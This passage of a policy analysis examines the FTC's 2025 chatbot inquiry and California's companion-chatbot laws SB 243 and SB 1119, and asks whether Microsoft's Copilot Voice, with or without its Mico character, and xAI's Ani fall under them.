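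### The federal inquiry

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they "develop and approve characters", and what they tell parents about the risks.

The FTC issued the orders under its 6(b) authority, which lets it conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. The orders therefore required companies to provide information but not to change their products. Microsoft was not among the companies that received orders, so the inquiry placed no direct obligation on it regarding Mico.

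The FTC had not published its findings by June 23, 2026, when its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that they would inform its enforcement strategy, which he suggested would be cautious at first. The report does not appear to have come out since. At the end of September, the FTC confirmed a separate, wider investigation into the risks of AI, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

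### California's companion chatbot law

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 into law on October 13, 2025, ten days before Microsoft introduced Mico. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet people's social needs, for example by having anthropomorphic features and sustaining a relationship across conversations.

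The law exempts three kinds of product:

- bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- video game characters that can talk only about the game, and not about subjects such as mental health or sex;
- stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses.

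An operator (anyone who offers the chatbot to people in California) must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The operator must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

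When an operator knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 also requires it to tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or urging them to have sex. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

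Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. According to the California Assembly, it would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation. On September 10, 2026, he signed a successor, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill.

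SB 1119 keeps the definition of a companion chatbot but replaces operators' duties towards users they know are minors. Operators must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Most of the new safeguards begin on July 1, 2027, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Unless a parent changes the settings, children will get at most one hour per session and two hours a day, with no push notifications. Memory of earlier conversations will also be off by default, with some exceptions for children aged 16 and over. Companies must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot and submit to independent audits.

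The law lists 14 kinds of behaviour that operators must take reasonable steps to prevent with children. One is expressing romantic interest, which is Ani's main activity. Others are excessive flattery, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion. None of the 14 concerns whether a chatbot has a face. A sad expression like Mico's might imply an emotion, but it would be hard to call it a claim to be capable of one.

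When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the text lets the operator either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. That is less strict than Lecher's account, which said operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. GovBuddy notes that most Californian laws take effect on January 1 of the following year, so the old duties towards known minors could lapse six months before most of the new ones start.

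Other states are considering their own laws. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills and warned of a patchwork of laws that would be hard to comply with and do little for children. Ambrose, who works at a Washington think tank, objects to age verification but favours parental controls. SB 1119 relies on both, and its time limits could hardly work without a way to identify children.

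### Would Copilot Voice with Mico have counted?

SB 243 applies to the whole AI system, not to the character it displays, so the useful comparison is between Copilot Voice with and without Mico.

| Part of the definition | With Mico | Without Mico |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a natural language interface | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive, human-like responses | Yes | Yes |
| Capable of meeting a user's social needs | Probably | Probably |
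| Anthropomorphic features | Yes: face, voice and wording | Yes: voice and wording |
| Able to sustain a relationship across interactions | Probably, through its memory | Probably, if the memory still works in the merged app |

The two uncertain parts depend on the terms "social needs" and "relationship", which the law doesn't define. Microsoft could argue that storing facts about someone doesn't create a relationship, just as recording a customer's allergies doesn't make a pharmacy their friend. But Microsoft had called Copilot a companion and promised empathy, and Andreou had said that users would "build this connection" with Mico. Those statements would make it awkward to argue in court that the product couldn't meet a social need.

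None of the exemptions seems to fit. The first covers bots used *only* for the listed purposes, and people also used the consumer Copilot to complain about their day. Copilot wasn't confined to a video game, and a phone app isn't a stand-alone speaker.

Lawyers and policy analysts have also read the definition broadly. Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm, advises that a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether it is covered, unless an exemption applies. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned before the signing that the bill might cover ordinary virtual assistants. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* considers the definition slightly broader than the one in New York's law, which refers to whether a chatbot keeps a user's history or starts conversations unprompted. A court could read the definition more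 narrowly than these analyses do.

Copilot Voice probably met the definition with Mico and probably still does, so removing the face would have been a poor way to escape the law. Microsoft also waited more than seven months after SB 243 would normally have taken effect, and it kept Mico in Learn Live, a tutoring mode likely to attract the young users these laws are mainly meant to protect. Microsoft gave two reasons for the removal, neither of which concerns regulation, and GeekWire and The Next Web attributed it to a change of strategy. Microsoft's lawyers may still have preferred Copilot to look less like a companion, but that is speculation.

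### If xAI took Ani away

After Microsoft removed Mico, Copilot's users could still do everything by voice that they had done before. If xAI removed Ani, her users would lose the affection level they had reached and be left with a general chatbot that they could have used all along. The quiet response to Mico's removal is therefore a poor guide to how they would react, and users' protests when Replika removed erotic role-play are a better one.

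Microsoft showed Mico, a mild, friendly blob, to voice users by default, while xAI offered flirtation and sex to people who went looking for it. Grok's companions could succeed commercially even if hardly anyone cared about Mico, so Mico's removal doesn't show that characters can't attract people.

The distinction between a companion product and an assistant with a character is less clear in practice, because Grok is also a general assistant and Microsoft marketed Copilot as a companion. One way to tell them apart is to ask what people would still use the product for if the character disappeared. SB 243 instead depends on what the software is capable of, so it can treat Ani and Copilot Voice alike even though people use them for very different things.

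Removing Ani's face would leave her other human-like cues in place, as removing Mico's did in Copilot. If xAI replaced her body with a plain circle, she could still flirt, remember the user and score her affection for the user. She would probably lose more of her appeal than Copilot did, since her looks are part of the attraction, but most of the reasons to worry about dependence would remain.

Usage figures are as hard to interpret for Ani as they were for Mico. If a man talks to her for three hours, that counts as 10,800 user active seconds by Musk's measure, whether or not he benefited from the conversation.
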